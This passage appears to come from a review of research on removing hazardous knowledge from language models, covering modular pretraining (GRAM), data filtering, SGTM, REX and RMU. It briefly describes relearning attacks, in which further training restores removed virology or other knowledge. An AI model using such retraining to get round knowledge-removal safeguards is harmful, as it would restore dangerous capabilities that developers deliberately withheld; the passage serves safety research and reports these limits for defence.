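Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. Their main experiments used virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text about virology always updates the virology module and updates the shared part of the network about half the time. Updating the shared part more often makes the complete model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge behind after the virology module is deleted.

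At every model size, deleting a module left a model much like one trained on filtered data. The gap between these models and an ordinary one grew with size for the removed subjects and stayed small for the others. GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the model with deleted modules did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for the filtered model. That still leaves a lot of ability, but at this scale much of it probably reflects general skill with language rather than knowledge of the subject.

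GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only about 500,000 tokens, compared with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge, as it would in a filtered model. They warn that where the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

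Modules have a practical advantage over filtering because a developer can train once, then give vetted researchers the complete model and release a version without the virology module. Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of subjects. GRAM needed a fifth as much training as filtering to produce the five versions Roland and colleagues wanted. SGTM can serve the same purpose, but with its usual settings the model was poor at biology even before deletion. Looser settings improved its biology but made the removal less complete.

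In experiments so far, keeping knowledge separate has worked better with larger models, but Rathi and Radford suggest that this trend might reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. A capable model may also work out the missing knowledge from what it was allowed to learn, and neither a filter nor a removable module prevents that.

### Developers' use of filtering and models already trained

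Many developers already filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues list statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but note that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how selective or robust the filtering is. The makers of some open biology models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's abilities with viruses by retraining it on the excluded genomes.

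Choosing what to exclude also gives developers power over what a model's users can learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, points out that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and filters based on language models can remove whole viewpoints.

None of this directly helps with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. Its developer can pay for a new training run or use a method such as UNDO, which rebuilds a damaged copy of the network at considerable cost. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead proposes REX, a method for moving the knowledge within mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX adds new experts and continues training so that only they learn from hazardous text. The original experts train on general text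 with the new ones switched off, and the hazardous knowledge in the original experts is supposed to fade from lack of use.

The developer deletes the new experts before release. Some hazardous knowledge may remain in the original weights, so REX ends with a light round of RMU to remove it. However, retraining easily reverses RMU and could restore any knowledge the deletion missed.
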